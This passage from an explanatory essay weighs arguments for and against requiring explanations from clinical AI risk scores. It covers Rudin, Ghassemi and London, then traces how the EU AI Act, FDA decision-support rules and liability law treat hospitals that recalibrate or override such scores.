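No trial has shown that explanations improve patients' care, so a requirement to provide them must be justified on other grounds. Some computer scientists want models that people can understand without a separate explanation, while others want proof of accuracy instead. Many ethicists think doctors owe patients reasons regardless of what experiments find. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have drawn on each of these views.

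### Models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and co-inventor of RiskSLIM, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes (models too complicated to read) for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. Her argument has three main premises:

1. A post hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
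2. People who rely on the explanation will therefore sometimes act on a false account of the model.
3. When the features have a clear meaning, as diagnoses and laboratory values do, developers can usually build an interpretable model that predicts about as well.

If Rudin is right, a hospital that buys a black box accepts false explanations for little or no gain in accuracy. She adds that people often have to combine a score with facts it leaves out, which is hard when they cannot see which facts it already includes. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version of her rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

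Rudin's premise that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes holds up fairly well for hospital records. Georgantas and Richiardi's points tables nearly matched XGBoost, and the pneumonia GAM beat a random forest, though AutoScore's nine-feature score lost more accuracy. Because the premise may not hold in a particular case, the milder rule, which requires developers to compare the two kinds of model, is easier to defend. Rudin's argument is weaker for scans, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

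The premise that explanations are false fits LIME, which approximates the model, better than SHAP, which can mislead through what readers infer from it. An approximation can still be useful. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews the arguments on both sides, including an analogy with the ideal gas law. No real gas obeys the law exactly, yet it explains why the pressure in a tyre rises as the tyre warms up. The analogy is limited because a doctor with a LIME chart does not know for which patients it fails, whereas an engineer knows that the gas law fails at very high pressures.

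### Proof of accuracy instead

In a 2021 paper, the medical AI researchers Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam shared Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations but, unlike her, warned against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They accept that explanations can help developers understand how a system behaves in general. For a single patient, however, a heat map may highlight the area of an X-ray that contains the pneumonia without showing whether the model responded to the pneumonia or to something else in the same place. The doctor then assumes the model used whatever she would have looked for herself. Since she cannot check the explanation, it gives her no good reason to trust the prediction. They argue that thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, directly measures the reliability that people hope an explanation will guarantee.

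The best reply is that a test can miss a fault that is also in the test data. The pneumonia GAM would have passed any test on patients from the same hospitals despite its mistake about asthma, but someone who read the curve could find the mistake. A randomised trial of the model in use would also have found it, but only after some patients had been harmed.

Tests can also miss errors in small groups. Suppose one patient in 500 takes a certain drug, and a sepsis score gives these patients a 10% risk when their true risk is 20%. A test on 10,000 patients would include 20 of them. The score would predict two cases and four would occur, but four or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time even if the score were right. A doctor who knew what weight to expect for the drug could see in an interpretable model that it was too low. Critics of explanations raise other objections. Cinà and colleagues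 (2025) collected seven, with arguments and counterarguments for each, and the matter remains unsettled.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine has never required an explanation of everything it uses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that these drugs work justifies their use. London adds that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so requiring explanations can lead people to favour a plausible story over a reliable result.

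A trial of heart drugs supports his point. Doctors once gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular beats often precede sudden death. In the trial, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Blackman and Veerapen also quote a warning that mechanistic reasoning alone has "a high degree of fallibility".

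But aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a risk score's accuracy depends on local patients, laboratories and treatment habits. Drugs are also tested in trials that measure patients' health, while most scores have only been shown to predict well on past records. London argues that regulators should limit each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. Hospitals have been less strict. Many were already using the first Epic sepsis model when outside researchers found that it performed poorly.

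### Consent, appeal and responsibility

Other writers begin with what doctors owe their patients. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* presents the argument that patients can give informed consent only if their doctor can explain the reasons for a treatment. A doctor who relies on a black-box model cannot explain how it reached its prediction, so the patient's consent is incomplete.

The first step is weak, because patients agree to a general anaesthetic without learning how it works. They need to know the likely benefit, the risks and the alternatives. For patient B, that means why the doctor suspects sepsis, how often such suspicions turn out to be wrong, and what antibiotics might do to him. Knowing that lactate contributed 0.96 in log-odds to his score would not help him decide. He may reasonably want to know that the hospital used a score, but staff can tell him that without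 explaining the model.

A stronger argument is that patients cannot challenge a decision if they do not know which facts counted against them. Someone with liver disease who is low on the transplant list can check the three blood results in the original MELD formula and point out an error or a missing diagnosis. She could do neither if a neural network had ranked her. This argument applies best when a score rations care or excludes a patient from it, and less well to a sepsis alert, which prompts a doctor to take a closer look.

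Many writers also argue for explainability on grounds of responsibility. Blackman and Veerapen quote the view that a clinician fails in due diligence if she makes treatment decisions from a prediction without knowing the factors behind it. They reply that such arguments often treat using clinical AI as relying on it alone. A doctor who has examined the patient, read the chart and looked at the score has her own reasons and can answer for them. They find the case against black boxes that act on their own compelling, but they don't think it rules out every tool that lacks an explanation.

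Whether a tool supports decisions or makes them depends on what doctors do on a busy shift, not on how the vendor describes it. A biased model's predictions misled clinicians even though they had the patient's details in front of them. Explanations did little to prevent this, so the evidence of overreliance supports better testing and training at least as much as it supports a duty to explain.

### European rules and their dates

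The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "providers" and "deployers". Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and sell or use it under their own name. Deployers, such as hospitals, use the system in their work. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Most software that calculates a patient's risk to guide diagnosis or treatment is a medical device that an outside body must assess, which generally makes it high-risk if it uses AI.

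The EU AI Act does not require interpretable models or name any method of explanation. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the current text, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy. They must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a vendor could argue that clear validation results and advice on thresholds are enough. The article also sets no test for whether an explanation describes the model correctly.

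The rules on human oversight are more definite. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to overreliance, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

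Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a narrow right to an explanation. They can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which include those for emergency triage and for decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not a sepsis or kidney-injury score on a ward. Other EU law also takes precedence over it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms, points to an existing right in the General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns decisions made solely by automated means. Decisions in which a doctor weighs a score with other evidence normally fall outside that right as well.

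None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a patient could rely on the right before then.

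Scores already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old scores unchanged, even when they are out of date.

These duties may be reduced before they take effect. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already protects patients equally well, and it can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further, exempting medical devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission applied them through a further act, according to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The European Parliament's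 health committee largely kept the wider proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports, and Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. Devices remain under the Act for now, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess them, points out.

### American rules

In the United States, software that explains its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Under a 2016 statute, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works with medical information, it supports a health professional's decisions, and it lets that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that fails any of these conditions.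 Its current guidance on the exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January.

Software can support independent review without a SHAP chart. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs, and a plain-language summary of how the algorithm was developed and validated. Another firm, Katten, adds that the software should show relevant facts about the individual patient and any other knowns and unknowns. A list of unknowns would have been useful in the CORONET experiment, where the score did not account for recent chemotherapy. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) argues that the previous guidance, from 2022, seemed to demand disclosures that were "virtually impossible to meet" and left vendors unsure how much they could keep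 secret.

Urgency makes the exemption harder to get. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers how urgent a decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. A ten-year heart-risk calculator used in a clinic appointment has a fair chance of qualifying. A sepsis alert is unlikely to qualify, and the FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and sends an alert as a medical device.

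Under the exemption, a vendor can avoid the FDA's review of its evidence by letting doctors check the reasoning, which is the reverse of what Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommended. The exemption makes sense only if doctors who can check the reasoning catch the errors, and in the CORONET experiment about half of them did not.

The FDA relies more on testing when it regulates changes to a device. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change, but since a 2022 amendment to the device statute it can get approval in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, allows changes that differ from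 site to site, so a plan could include recalibration for each hospital.

From January 2025, a separate federal rule required companies seeking federal certification for their record software to let users see 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supplied. These included its intended use, its inputs, the data behind it, and the results of tests for accuracy and fairness. The list described the tool as a whole and did not explain individual predictions, but the TREWS doctor who asked whether the patients in the training data looked like his own could have found the answer there. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a deregulation package. Hospitals would be wise to require the same information in their contracts.

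### Changing a score before anyone uses it

Clinicians who advise on a score's design take on no legal duties under the AI Act by doing so. The developer is responsible for the score, including the choice of outcome and features. A hospital that develops a score can become the provider, but European device law has lighter rules for devices made and used only within a hospital. These devices need no outside assessor, which suggests that the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to them. The hospital must be able to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

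A short points-based score can avoid these rules. If doctors add up a five-item score from a printed card, there is no software for the FDA or the AI Act to regulate, even if an algorithm chose the items. This gives developers an incentive to build simple models, which Rudin might welcome, but no regulator checks whether the card's points suit the patients or whether its outcome label is sensible.

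### Editing and recalibrating

European law is strictest when a hospital edits a finished model. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. It then needs technical documentation, a quality management system and a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3, a modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its own assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. Redrawing the asthma curve in a vendor's pneumonia model would probably qualify, because the edit changes the model's accuracy and nobody has assessed the new version.

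The original vendor would then stop being the provider of that system. It would still have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, subject to its trade secrets. Hospitals can't usually demand this much help, but few would want the responsibility that comes with it. Sending the vendor the evidence and asking it to make the edit would be simpler.

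Whether recalibration counts as a substantial modification depends on what the vendor planned. Article 13 requires the instructions to list any changes the provider planned in advance. According to Recital 128, an explanatory note in the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use are not a substantial modification if the provider planned them and the assessment covered them. A vendor that trains its model on each hospital's patients, as Epic does, could describe that procedure in its assessment and so keep responsibility for the local versions. If the vendor planned nothing, it is unclear whether a hospital that only shifts the baseline has made a substantial modification.

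Suppose a hospital lowers the invented sepsis score's log-odds by 0.76 and keeps the alert threshold at 25%. It could get the same alerts by leaving the score alone and raising the threshold to about 42%. Lowering the score changes the model's output and might make the hospital a provider, whereas raising the threshold changes a setting, which the instructions will often allow. Raising the threshold is therefore legally safer, but doctors would keep seeing percentages that are too high.

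American law has no close equivalent to Article 25. A manufacturer can include edits and recalibration in its change plan, but the plan does not authorise a hospital to make changes on its own. Under federal rules, licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register as manufacturers. It is uncertain whether this exemption covers a hospital group that retrains a model for hundreds of doctors.

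### Departing from the score for one patient

Doctors have the most freedom when they override the score for a single patient. In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act will require the software to be designed so that doctors can do this. In the United States, the exemption for decision-support software assumes that the doctor does not rely primarily on it. A hospital policy that forced staff to follow a score would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

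Neither set of rules governs how doctors adjust a score, or requires them to record the size of the adjustment or the reason for it. The European logs will record what the system did, and the hospital may delete them after six months. A hospital that wants to learn whether its doctors' overrides are right, or to turn a common one into a fixed correction, as the American organ network did for liver cancer, has to keep its own records.

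The rules also leave open who is liable when an adjustment causes harm. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. New product-liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under them, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. These rules do not settle whether a doctor was negligent to follow an incorrect score or override a correct one. Courts judge that by the ordinary standard of care, so the Duke doctors' fear of lawsuits is understandable. A doctor's best evidence would be a note of what she knew that the score did not take into account.
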